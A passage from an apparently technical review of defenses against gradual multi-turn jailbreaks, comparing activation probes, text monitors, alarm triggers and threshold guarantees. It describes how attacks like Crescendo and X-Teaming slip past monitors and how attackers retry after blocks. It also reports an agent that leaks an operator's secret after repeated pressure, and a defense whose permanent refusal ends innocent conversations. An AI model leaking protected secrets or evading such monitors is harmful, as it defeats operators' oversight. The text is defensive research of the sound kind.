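Corll's alternative starts with the highest message score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern. Four messages that each score 0.5 average 0.5, but this rule gives them 0.95. The rule uses the share of matching messages, not their number, so a long chat doesn't accumulate a high score just by continuing. A probe gives almost every message some positive score, so a developer applying this rule to a probe would first have to decide which scores count as suspicious.

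The rule caught 90.8% of attacks in Corll's test and flagged 1.2% of benign conversations. The test favored the detector because Corll assembled most of the attacks from phrases in the same categories the detector searches for. The rule caught none of the conversations resembling Crescendo, since pooling cannot recover a signal that is missing from the individual message scores.

Averaging can still work well when the evidence is spread throughout a conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations with serious real-world consequences, such as medical ones. Probes that averaged over all tokens, with equal or learned weights, did best overall. A probe that used only the last token did consistently poorly, and maximum pooling came close to the best on just one dataset.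 The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole context. Detecting a gradual attack may be more like this task than like searching for one dangerous sentence, but the study did not test such attacks.

### Why hidden states may behave differently

The window affects a gradient partly because of how a model computes it. For a weight matrix W that the model applies at every token position, the gradient is a sum over positions:

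gradient of W = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters the matrix at position i, and δᵢ measures how much the matrix's output at that position affects the loss. Every harmless message can add terms to the sum that may point away from the unsafe reference. A probe on the last token reads only one vector. Attention can give a relevant earlier sentence a large weight in that vector and small talk very little, so adding harmless text does not necessarily dilute the signal in the same way.

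Sheta and colleagues gave the model only the message being scored. In a working defense, the model has already read the whole conversation, so even if a probe reads only the hidden states of the newest message, those states reflect everything before it. A developer therefore has to choose both how much text the model reads and which of the resulting hidden states the probe combines. It may be better for the model to read the full conversation, since the harmfulness directions tested by Husieva and Alvarez generally worked best with the full history. The probe may still work better if it combines hidden states from only a short window.

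Attention does not rule out dilution. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their probes scored the same harmful reply as more benign when more of the conversation preceded it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that adding benign sentences to a harmful prompt lowers a harm score averaged over its tokens, and that giving high-scoring tokens more weight prevents most of this effect. Language models that classify text directly can also miss harmful material. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models became worse at finding a fixed number of harmful sentences as the harmless text around them grew.

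Training data could also matter. The gradient reference came from single prompts, and directions learned from multi-turn attacks have worked better for hidden states. Sheta and colleagues tried a reference built from multi-turn attacks, and its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original. The trial used only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, which is too few to settle the question.

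### Production probes on long inputs

AI companies face dilution on a larger scale, because some inputs run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, noted that probes averaging over all tokens perform worse on long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. They used a moving average of the token scores sₜ instead:

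eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁

The average starts at zero, and the final score is the highest value it reaches. A single token scoring 1 among zeros gives a final score of 0.5. Three such tokens in a row raise the average to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. The rule partly discounts isolated spikes, and harmless text elsewhere in the input doesn't change the final score as long as it scores below the peak.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several pooling rules for Gemini. Their long inputs combined a request with code. The benign inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a 100-token request would be about 0.01% of an input that long. The attacks contained a harmful request before, after or between blocks of code. Except where the table notes otherwise, the researchers trained the probes only on shorter inputs.

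| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Highest individual tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
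| Learned weights, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first and third rows show the effect of pooling most clearly, because both use linear probes trained in the same way. Replacing the mean with the highest moving average almost eliminated missed attacks in long inputs, but also flagged many more benign inputs. The ten-token average kept both error rates low. Training on long inputs worked about as well, but required 22 times the resources.

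The rules that worked best on long inputs did not solve multi-turn detection. The ten-token probe still had trouble with escalating conversations, and the two rules that missed the fewest attacks flagged at least 70% of the benign conversations about security. These false positive rates are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests a test set of only 61 conversations, so they are imprecise. A difference between the two tasks is still plausible, because a harmful request buried in code is explicit wherever it appears, while a gradual attack may contain no explicit request until late.

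Anthropic's newer probe also pools over a short span. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens during training and use a moving average when the model is running. One flag at any point stops the reply, so in effect this is maximum pooling over time. Their training loss gives more weight to positions with high scores:

weight at position t ∝ exp(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score before the sigmoid. Two positions with scores of −3 and 2 would receive about 0.7% and 99.3% of the weight. This weighting helps when an exchange has one label but begins harmlessly, because the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. It could also help with gradual attacks, which begin harmlessly too. The researchers truncated their test inputs to 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

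These probes use spans of 10 or 16 tokens, much shorter than the windows in the gradient study. Such a span is often shorter than a sentence, but its hidden states can reflect earlier text.

Alfano and colleagues also tested their recurrent probe for Beam on long conversations and measured detection by how much text preceded each passage. All the probes and text classifiers they compared became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, but the recurrent probe remained the most accurate throughout. Only 29 conversations had a passage with at least 128,000 tokens before it. Length may not be the only cause of the decline, because passages at different positions also differed in content.

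The recurrent probe falsely flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, which ran up to about a million tokens. A probe without recurrent memory flagged 0.65%, and one that used learned weights over all earlier tokens flagged 1.62%. But ordinary coding is an easier benign test than legitimate security work, and on the researchers' main test set, which was harder, the recurrent probe's false positive rate was 5.44% at the same setting.

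The extra memory was most useful for locating harm within a conversation. The best probes of each type were about equally good at detecting whether a conversation contained anything harmful, but the recurrent probe was better at identifying which passages were harmful. Training on a label for each passage improved this further. A defense that steers individual replies needs this accuracy because it must distinguish harm in the current exchange from harm in one that the model has already refused.

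## Deciding when to intervene

The simplest trigger fires the first time a probe's score passes a threshold, which is how Hu and colleagues define an early warning. A lower threshold catches attacks sooner but interrupts more harmless conversations. Other triggers require several high scores, or use a threshold chosen so that the defense misses no more than a given share of attacks.

### Combining scores from several turns

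A gradual attack may never produce one clearly high score. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a trigger that instead adds up small amounts of excess risk, a method known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum):

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the log-odds of the turn's risk score r, or log(r/(1 − r)), and κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. The total G starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when G reaches a level A. For example, suppose κ is −3 and A is 4. Three turns with risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bring the total to 0.8, 2.4 and 4.6, so the alarm goes off at the third turn even though no score is above 0.3.

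With this choice of κ, the total tends to creep upward in a long benign conversation, because random rises and falls balance on average but the total can't go below zero. A baseline slightly above the benign average would prevent this but would slow detection. Adding up scores also doesn't help if an attack's turns score no higher than ordinary ones. In a test reported in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a CUSUM monitor flagged 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of conversations that did not end in a jailbreak.

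Another option is to require several high scores in a row. Suppose a detector flags 5% of benign turns, independently of one another. Intervening after a single flag would interrupt 64% of benign 20-turn conversations, while waiting for three in a row would interrupt about 0.2%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a user who raises a sensitive subject often stays on it for several turns. The rule also delays intervention by two turns, which is a lot for a short attack. The successful Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues generated averaged 3.1 user messages.

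*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of three consecutive high scores within a single reply. As the model writes each token, TrajGuard measures whether the hidden states in eight layers are closer to those of harmful instructions or benign ones. It averages this score over the last eight tokens and triggers when the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Waiting for three tokens adds negligible delay. But neighboring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so three consecutive high averages are much weaker evidence than three independent high scores.

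### False alarms in long conversations

If a detector flags 0.5% of benign turns and the turns are independent, the share of benign 20-turn conversations with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over 100 turns, the share is about 39%. To keep it at 1% over 20 turns, the detector could flag no more than about 0.05% of turns.

Because turns in a real conversation are not independent, the share of conversations flagged could be far below 9.5% but only slightly above it. It could range from 0.5%, if the detector flagged every turn of a few conversations and none in the rest, to 10%, if it never flagged the same conversation twice. Clustered flags are likely to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security researchers whose work resembles an attack.

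### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will produce mostly false flags. The best combined result for Kulkarni's trajectory probes was 89.4% detection at 2.4% false positives. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations would include 100 attacks, and the probe would flag about 89 of them. It would also flag about 2,400 of the 99,900 benign conversations, so only about 3.6% of its flags would be real attacks.

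The next table repeats the calculation for other attack rates. The last column uses the 4.6% false positive rate implied by Kulkarni's separate results for each data source.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Flags that are real, at 2.4% false positives | Flags that are real, at 4.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
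| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

What a defense should do with a flag depends on these shares. Let p be the share of flags that are real, B the benefit of stopping an attack and C the cost of interrupting an innocent user. Intervening is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

At p = 3.6%, B has to be about 27 times C. Refusing to answer or ending the conversation places a substantial burden on an innocent user, so a flag this unreliable justifies it only if the possible harm is very serious. A mild response, such as running a slower and more accurate check, barely affects the user and is much easier to justify.

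A second check on each flag can make a severe response reasonable. If it confirmed 95% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, about 41% of the confirmed flags would be real, and overall detection would fall only from 89.4% to 84.9%. These rates are invented, and a second check that relied on the same cues as the probe would remove fewer false alarms.

TrajGuard works in two stages. When its hidden-state trigger fires, it pauses the reply and has a language model, which in the main tests was the protected model itself, judge the prompt and the text so far. If the judge finds the text safe, TrajGuard resets its risk score and the reply continues. On benign prompts to Vicuna 7B, the full system raised the false positive rate by 1.0 percentage point. Without the judge, when every trigger stopped the reply, the rate rose by 18.4 points. Liu and colleagues also tried running the judge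 every 40 tokens without the trigger. The false positive rate was the same as for the full system, but the average delay per reply was about 750 milliseconds instead of 190.

*SafeDream* also has an intermediate stage. When the running total passes a set fraction of the alarm level, the system starts analyzing the conversation more closely but does not yet raise the alarm.

### The turn at which a reply completes the harm

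A correct flag can still come too early or too late. Blocking a conversation at its first vague question would stop an attack, but would also stop many people who only wanted an answer to that question. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, define the ideal moment as the earliest turn at which the reply would make the conversation sufficient for harm:

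t* = the first turn t at which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

Here g is the harmful goal, and xₜ contains the earlier conversation, the new user message and the reply the model has drafted but not yet sent. Suff equals 1 if this information is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. If Suff never equals 1, as in any benign conversation, t* is infinite.

The turn t* depends on what the model writes as well as on what the user asks. In the example of the unreleased novel, t* is turn 3 if the answer about the last chapter gives away the ending. If that answer is vague and only the longer version reveals the ending, t* is turn 4, even though the user's messages are the same.

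TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built on this definition, takes text as input, not hidden states. It checks each drafted reply and either passes or blocks it before the user sees it, without access to the user's goal.

To train it, the researchers needed conversations with a labeled t*. They took 400 harmful and 400 benign goals in chemistry and cybersecurity from an existing collection. For each harmful goal, an automated attacker tried different lines of questioning until a language model judged the information sufficient. A second model then checked that the information was sufficient at that turn but not one turn earlier. The benign conversations use similar technical vocabulary for harmless purposes. With 20 conversations per goal, the dataset contains 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations.

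The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pass every turn before t* and block at t*. They then used reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations to reward the same behavior. They penalized the model for letting the harmful reply through, for blocking a benign conversation and for blocking an attack too early. The penalty for blocking early was smaller the closer the block came to t*.

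The table shows results on conversations about goals that were not in the monitor's training data. All recorded attacks end at t*, so a missed attack is one that the monitor never blocked.

| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading both sides | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
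| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, one label per conversation | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, label for each turn | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks, but only about half of those at the right turn, t*. Blocks were 1.02 turns away from t* on average, so the early ones came about two turns too soon. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by about 20 percentage points, and roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from early blocks.

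The defense intervenes in one in six benign conversations, a considerable false-positive rate. The researchers chose these conversations because they resemble attacks, so the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be much lower. But a service used by chemists or security professionals might see a similar rate, since their legitimate questions can also resemble attacks.

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor must read the drafted reply to intervene at the right time. The argument is convincing in principle, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of reading the reply. All the monitors they trained read the replies, and the two GPT-5.2 monitors differed in their instructions as well as in the text they read. The GPT-5.2 monitor that read only user messages missed far fewer attacks than the other.

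TurnGate was less reliable on subjects it had not been trained on. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. It was also less reliable against a live attacker that could back up and try another approach after a block. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% with five rounds.

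The labels also have limits because t*, the point at which information becomes sufficient, depends on what the attacker already knows. The researchers treat t* as an estimate.

In a later study, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) retrained TurnGate several times, varying how many later turns could influence the reward for each decision. Including more turns seemed better at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the differences almost disappeared once each version had its own threshold, which suggests that the choice of threshold matters more than the number of turns. For the version that used all later turns, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.46 reduced missed attacks from 30.6% to 22.3% and raised blocked benign conversations from 18.2% to 22.0%.

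Every version separated the turn that completes the harm from all other turns with an AUROC of about 0.81, which is moderate. Most of the difficulty is therefore in recognizing that turn, and changing the threshold cannot remove it.

### A guaranteed limit on missed attacks

A developer may prefer to choose an acceptable rate of missed attacks first and derive the threshold from it. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a defense that sets its threshold this way using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate.

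Conf-Guard scores each turn and ends the conversation when the score indicates enough risk. The score combines the jailbreak probability from an existing safety classifier with the distance between the turn's text embedding and those of the five most similar turns in a benign collection. Both inputs are based on text, but the method works with any single score per turn, so a developer could use it with a hidden-state probe.

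To set the threshold, the developer needs recorded attacks in which the first harmful reply is labeled. For each attack, the developer finds the highest risk score up to and including that reply. The reply's own score is included because the defense can still withhold the reply. With a threshold at or below the highest score, the defense would have stopped the attack in time.

Suppose the developer has 99 recorded attacks and wants to stop at least 90% of new ones. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest peak, which would have stopped 90 of the 99. If a new attack comes from the same source, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It escapes if its peak is among the lowest ten, which has a 10% chance of happening. In general, for n recorded attacks and a target share γ, the threshold must be low enough to stop at least (n + 1)γ of them.

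The guarantee holds for a collection of any size, but a small collection can make it useless. With 15 recorded attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold would have to stop 15.2 of the 15. This is impossible, so the only way to meet the guarantee is to end every conversation immediately. Avoiding this at a 95% target requires at least 19 recorded attacks.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a defense that ends every conversation satisfies it. The number of innocent users a defense interrupts depends on how well its score separates attacks from benign conversations. The next table shows Conf-Guard's results with its threshold set to interrupt 5% of benign conversations. The model under attack had instructions to comply with the final request, so the results measure the guard and not the model's own refusals.

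| Source of the attacks | Target share stopped | Share stopped in the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| People (the MHJ collection) | 44.5% | 52.8% |

The small shortfall in the first row is within sampling error. Conf-Guard stopped only about half of the human attacks, which are the more realistic test. The benign conversations in that row came from WildChat, and the gradient detector also did poorly on this pair of collections. A developer who required 95% protection against human attacks would have to accept many more interruptions. The last row is based on 89 attacks and 89 benign conversations, so its exact values are uncertain.

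### Do adaptive attacks satisfy the assumptions?

The guarantee assumes that the recorded attacks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them, so it can hold even when an attacker adapts every message to the model's last reply. It holds if the developer hires red teams at random and future attackers resemble them.

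A threshold set on past attacks is no longer guaranteed to stop the target share of new ones if attackers change their methods between conversations. They may learn from being blocked, or switch to a technique that did not exist when the developer collected the attacks. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by setting thresholds with ten attack strategies and testing on three others, including Crescendo. The share of attacks stopped usually still met the target, but fell short with some classifiers.

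The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. If a defense stops each attempt with 95% probability and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. Crescendo also makes repeated attempts within a single conversation, by deleting a refused message and rewording it. Conf-Guard prevents this by ending the conversation after the first block, but the attacker can open a new one.

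The proof applies when the defense ends the conversation, because a stricter threshold can then only end it earlier. It does not cover steering. When the defense steers one reply and lets the user continue, the later turns differ from those in the recorded attacks, and a stricter threshold could in principle lead to a worse outcome. A developer would need new calibration data from steered conversations and a different argument for the guarantee.

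### How many turns do the work

The time available for a warning depends on how many turns an attack needs. In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues removed the earliest user messages from successful multi-turn attacks. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final user messages that achieves the same level of harm as the whole attack.

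The tests ran X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B and TROJail, an attack that uses a specially trained model, against Llama 3.1 8B. For attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged 50% to 60% of the original length. In the largest sample of long attacks, 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming conversations, it averaged 51.2%, or about 2.6 messages. Among two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in roughly 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail.

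The removed messages may still have been useful, because the attacker may have needed the model's early replies to find the messages that eventually worked. The horizons may also look shorter than they are, because a model's replies vary and each shorter version is another chance to succeed by luck.

The result may not apply to Crescendo either, since the attack's messages refer directly to the model's earlier text. In the swear-word example, the final message was much less likely to succeed without the first one.

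Even so, the study is a reason not to count on a long warning. An attacker who has already found a working sequence can send only its last two or three messages, which leaves the defense one or two turns before the harmful reply. An attacker who is still searching gives the defense more turns to observe, and even a message that the attack doesn't need may reveal its purpose. The study did not test whether a detector could use those early messages. Some researchers try to gain time by forecasting when harm will appear instead of waiting for signs of it, as in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026).

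A defense can also work without advance warning by checking the reply itself. TurnGate checks after the model has finished writing, so a defense that uses steering would have to discard the draft and generate a new reply. TrajGuard checks while the model is writing, and it usually detected attacks 18 to 33 tokens into the reply. Only one of the 12 attacks it was tested on, ActorAttack, was a gradual conversation. TrajGuard reduced that attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 9%.

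## Whether hidden states tell more than the transcript

TurnGate and Conf-Guard work from the text of a conversation, which any developer can log. A model computes its hidden states from that text and its own weights, so someone with both could reproduce everything a probe could find. Reading the hidden states directly could still help, because interpreting the text takes a lot of computation that the model has already done. Hidden states also reflect how this particular model interprets the conversation, which a separate monitor can only infer. The value of either advantage depends on how well text monitors perform without it.

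### Text monitors that remember earlier turns

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a defense that needs no training. It prompts a language model to make three judgments. The first rates the risk of the newest message from 1 to 5, the second decides whether the conversation as a whole shows malicious intent, and the third decides whether the model's own reply might help someone cause harm. A formula combines them:

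F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αH² + βM²)

R is the rating of the new message. H and M are the previous turn's judgments of the history and the model's reply. Each equals a constant γ if the judgment was unfavorable and 0 otherwise. The factor in front of the square root shrinks as R rises, because a message rated 5 is enough reason to refuse on its own.

Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 2 (invented values). After a clean conversation, a message rated 2 has a score of 2, and the model answers normally. If both earlier judgments were unfavorable, the same message scores about 4.1, above THRD's refusal threshold of 3.5. The model answers cautiously when the score is between 2 and 3.5. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation.

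On Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming succeeded on 86.7% of HarmBench requests without a defense and on 1.6% with THRD. Removing the check on the model's replies raised the rate to 17.1%, so the replies contain evidence that the other two judgments miss. Removing the analysis of the history raised it to 26.1%, while removing the permanent refusal raised it only to 5.2%.

That refusal may harm innocent users, since a single false alarm in the middle of a long conversation would end it. The study's over-refusal test cannot measure this harm because it uses single harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Refusals of these prompts rose only from 16.0% to 18.8%. THRD also adds 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card.

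Recast, the system described in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, estimates when harm will first appear. A standard text encoder converts each turn into a vector. One part of the network tracks the last few turns, while another keeps a fixed number of memory slots for older material, so an early detail can become relevant again when a later message uses it. Recast combines the two with a measure of how they have changed since the previous turn, then estimates the chance that harm will first appear one, two or three turns from now. The warning score is the sum of these three probabilities, so estimates of 10%, 20% and 25% give a score of 0.55, which triggers a warning at a threshold of 0.5.

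The training data contained 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign conversations. The researchers made some of the benign ones by rewriting the risky turns of attacks to be about safety, a control that Kulkarni's data lacked. Recast warned before 88.3% of safety failures, with a mean lead time of 2.41 turns and a false alarm rate of 12.3%. The false alarm rate was 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% in those of eight or more.

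Across four attack methods and three models, Recast lowered the average attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%, and THRD lowered it to 45.7%. Adding a guard model to filter the replies lowered Recast's rate to 40.4%.

Oddly, the system gives a warning for 88% of failures but prevents only about a third of successful attacks. Unfamiliar attack methods can't fully explain this, because ActorAttack was in the training data and its success rate on GPT-4o still fell only from 79.2% to 47.8%. The conversations used to measure warnings may have been easier than attacks in which the attacker responds to the model's replies.

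Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use a recurrent network, as Alfano and colleagues did for hidden states, but feed it text embeddings. A small encoder turns each user message into a vector, and the network updates its memory h:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new memory, computed from the message and the old memory. The network also computes zₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory to replace. At z = 0.1, each message leaves 90% of the old memory in place, so five harmless remarks would still leave 59% of what an earlier suspicious message contributed. The final classifier receives both the memory and the newest message, so earlier messages don't dilute a blatant request.

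DeepContext caught 83% of 210 attacks, and 86% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.84. Those figures imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 benign conversations, or 3.5%. The first flag came after 4.24 turns on average. The best ready-made detector reached an F1 of 0.67, but DeepContext had the advantage of training on 437,058 conversations, some from the same collections as the test attacks. The attacks and benign conversations also came from different collections, and the attacks were longer, with a median of seven turns against four. As in Kulkarni's tests, a detector could have scored higher by recognizing either difference.

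The same study found more evidence of dilution. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 when given the last five turns and 0.42 when given the whole conversation. None of the four language models tested this way did better with the whole conversation.

The hierarchical transformer built by Hu and colleagues encodes each turn (one message from either side) separately and then compares the turns. An encoder reads up to 256 tokens of each turn and produces a summary vector. A second network applies attention across the summaries and can also attend to individual words in any turn. Encoding 24 turns of 256 tokens as one text would require comparing 6,144² ≈ 37.7 million token pairs in each encoder layer, while encoding them separately requires 24 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million.

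On 14,038 test conversations, 42% of them attacks, this model had an F1 of 0.9394. It caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of benign conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on the researchers' 98,626 labeled conversations, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second network, which compares messages with one another, with a simple average of the summaries, detection fell to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%. The test scored each conversation once, up to the last user message, so it doesn't show how early the model would detect an attack.

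### The neural barrier function

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow the idea of keeping a machine within safe limits from control engineering. Their method resembles the hidden-state defenses in name only. Its "hidden state" comes from an external sentence encoder, MPNet or DistilRoBERTa, and a small network trained on recorded conversations, rather than from the target model. Its "steering" is a filter that blocks risky messages without changing the model's activations.

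The state x changes with each user message:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

Here uₖ is the embedding of the message. During training, the network also learns to predict the embedding of the model's reply, which helps the state represent what the conversation has covered. After training, the network updates the state using only the user's messages. This could be a weakness against Crescendo, because the state reflects the replies the network predicts rather than the ones the model gave.

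A second network predicts how a judge would rate the coming reply on a five-point harm scale. The filter computes

h = P(unsafe) − the highest probability of any safe rating

and blocks the message when h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. Suppose the unsafe rating has a probability of 0.30 and the four safe ones have 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Then h is −0.05, and the message passes unless η is at least 0.05.

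The barrier is a boundary around the conversations in which no plausible next message can obtain a harmful reply. The barrier condition requires the conversation to be inside this boundary now and to stay inside after the next exchange. If that is true at every turn, even a patient attacker never gets a harmful reply. In practice, the filter checks only the message the user has sent, because nobody can check every plausible one. The proof also assumes that the learned networks describe the conversation correctly. The case for the defense therefore depends on its test results.

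With the margin η set to 0, the filter lowered Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 45.0% to 36.0%. With η = 0.001, the rate fell to 18.0%, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 66.0% to 46.7% because the filter also blocked many ordinary questions. Such a small margin has a large effect because many scores lie close to zero. In one published example, the message that completed an attack scored 0.0002 and an acceptable replacement scored −0.0009, so a margin of 0.001 would block both.

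A barrier can also be a classifier on the target's own hidden states, as in *BarrierSteer* (2026). In one test, the rate of harmful replies more than tripled when the researchers replaced the nonlinear classifier with a linear probe.

### Why results from different datasets cannot be ranked

The hierarchical transformer's 92.1% detection at 2.8% false positives is close to the 89.4% at 2.4% that Kulkarni reports for trajectory probes, but the two detectors were tested on different conversations. Results can vary widely between studies, even for the same defense. With THRD protecting Llama 3 8B, the X-Teaming attack succeeded 1.6% of the time in Ma and colleagues' study and 45.9% of the time in the Recast study. The two teams used different collections of harmful requests, and a team that runs someone else's defense as a baseline may also configure it differently. A gap of a few points between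 two defenses in separate studies therefore doesn't show which is better.

The measures differ too. An F1 score depends on how common attacks are in the test set. If only one conversation in 100 were an attack, the hierarchical transformer's F1 would fall from 0.94 to about 0.39. An attack success rate depends partly on how often the target model would have refused anyway. A lead time of 2.41 turns is possible only in attacks that last long enough.

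### Tests on the same conversations

A fair comparison would give a text monitor and a probe the same conversations and the same training labels. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a strong text detector and successful gradual jailbreaks. The nearest comparisons come from related tasks.

In the multi-turn cyberattack tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed fewer attacks than the selected probe but flagged more benign conversations.

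*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. An AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent, acting as a colleague, asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. A linear probe reads the hidden state at the last input token, just before the agent starts to write. The text monitors read the same input or its latest message with the secret masked. Raghav compares each leak only with harmless outputs from the same scenario and round, so a detector can't score better just by tracking the conversation's length.

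| Detector, tested on Qwen3 32B | Trained on labeled examples from this task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | Yes | 0.98 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Yes | 0.96 |
| Jev, a commercial text monitor | No | 0.75 |

When each flagged about 5% of benign outputs, the probe caught 82% of leaks and Jev caught 26%. Most of this advantage came from training on labeled examples rather than from the hidden states, since the word-frequency classifier did almost as well as the probe by reading only the latest message. The remaining difference of 0.02 between the probe and the classifier could be chance, because the test set had only 38 leaks.

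The text classifier's result may not carry over to jailbreaks. The test episodes reused the six scenarios from development, and in those scenarios certain phrases may reliably come before a leak. An attacker who varies the wording would make word frequencies less useful.

In Raghav's results, the probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, which indicates that it responds mainly to the agent being about to disclose something. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak. A probe like this may work as a last check before a reply, but it would not warn several turns ahead.

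Alfano and colleagues compared their recurrent probe with text monitors on much longer conversations. The probe was much better than Kimi K3, an open-weight language model, at finding individual harmful passages, but their results for whole conversations were close.

| Measure, at the same calibration target | Recurrent probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
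| Benign passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Benign conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The conversation-level gap was wider at a stricter setting, where the two detected 80.2% and 64.9% of harmful conversations while flagging about 1% of benign ones. But on isolated requests, all three language models in the study did better than the probe when false positives had to stay below 10%.

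This comparison also mixes the effect of using hidden states with the effect of training. The probe learned from labeled passages, while the language models received only a written policy and judged each passage in a single step. The labels came from a language model that read the text and worked through a longer series of questions, so the probe learned to reproduce judgments made from the transcript. Its success shows that a small network can make such judgments quickly, but not that hidden states contain evidence missing from the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues more generally that an activation monitor's gain over a text monitor does not prove access to privileged information.

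Other comparisons favor probes but leave the same question open. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes outperformed three language models and two guard models on WildGuard, a collection of labeled prompts. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and the language models, such as GPT-4o mini, are now old. Das and Fioretto report that their probes matched or outperformed text-based filters in privacy attacks and were more efficient.

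### Cost, interpretation and access

The clearest advantage of probes over a large text monitor is that they need little computation. Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four graphics processors. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of those processors reduced output by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth processor reduced output by 0.6%.

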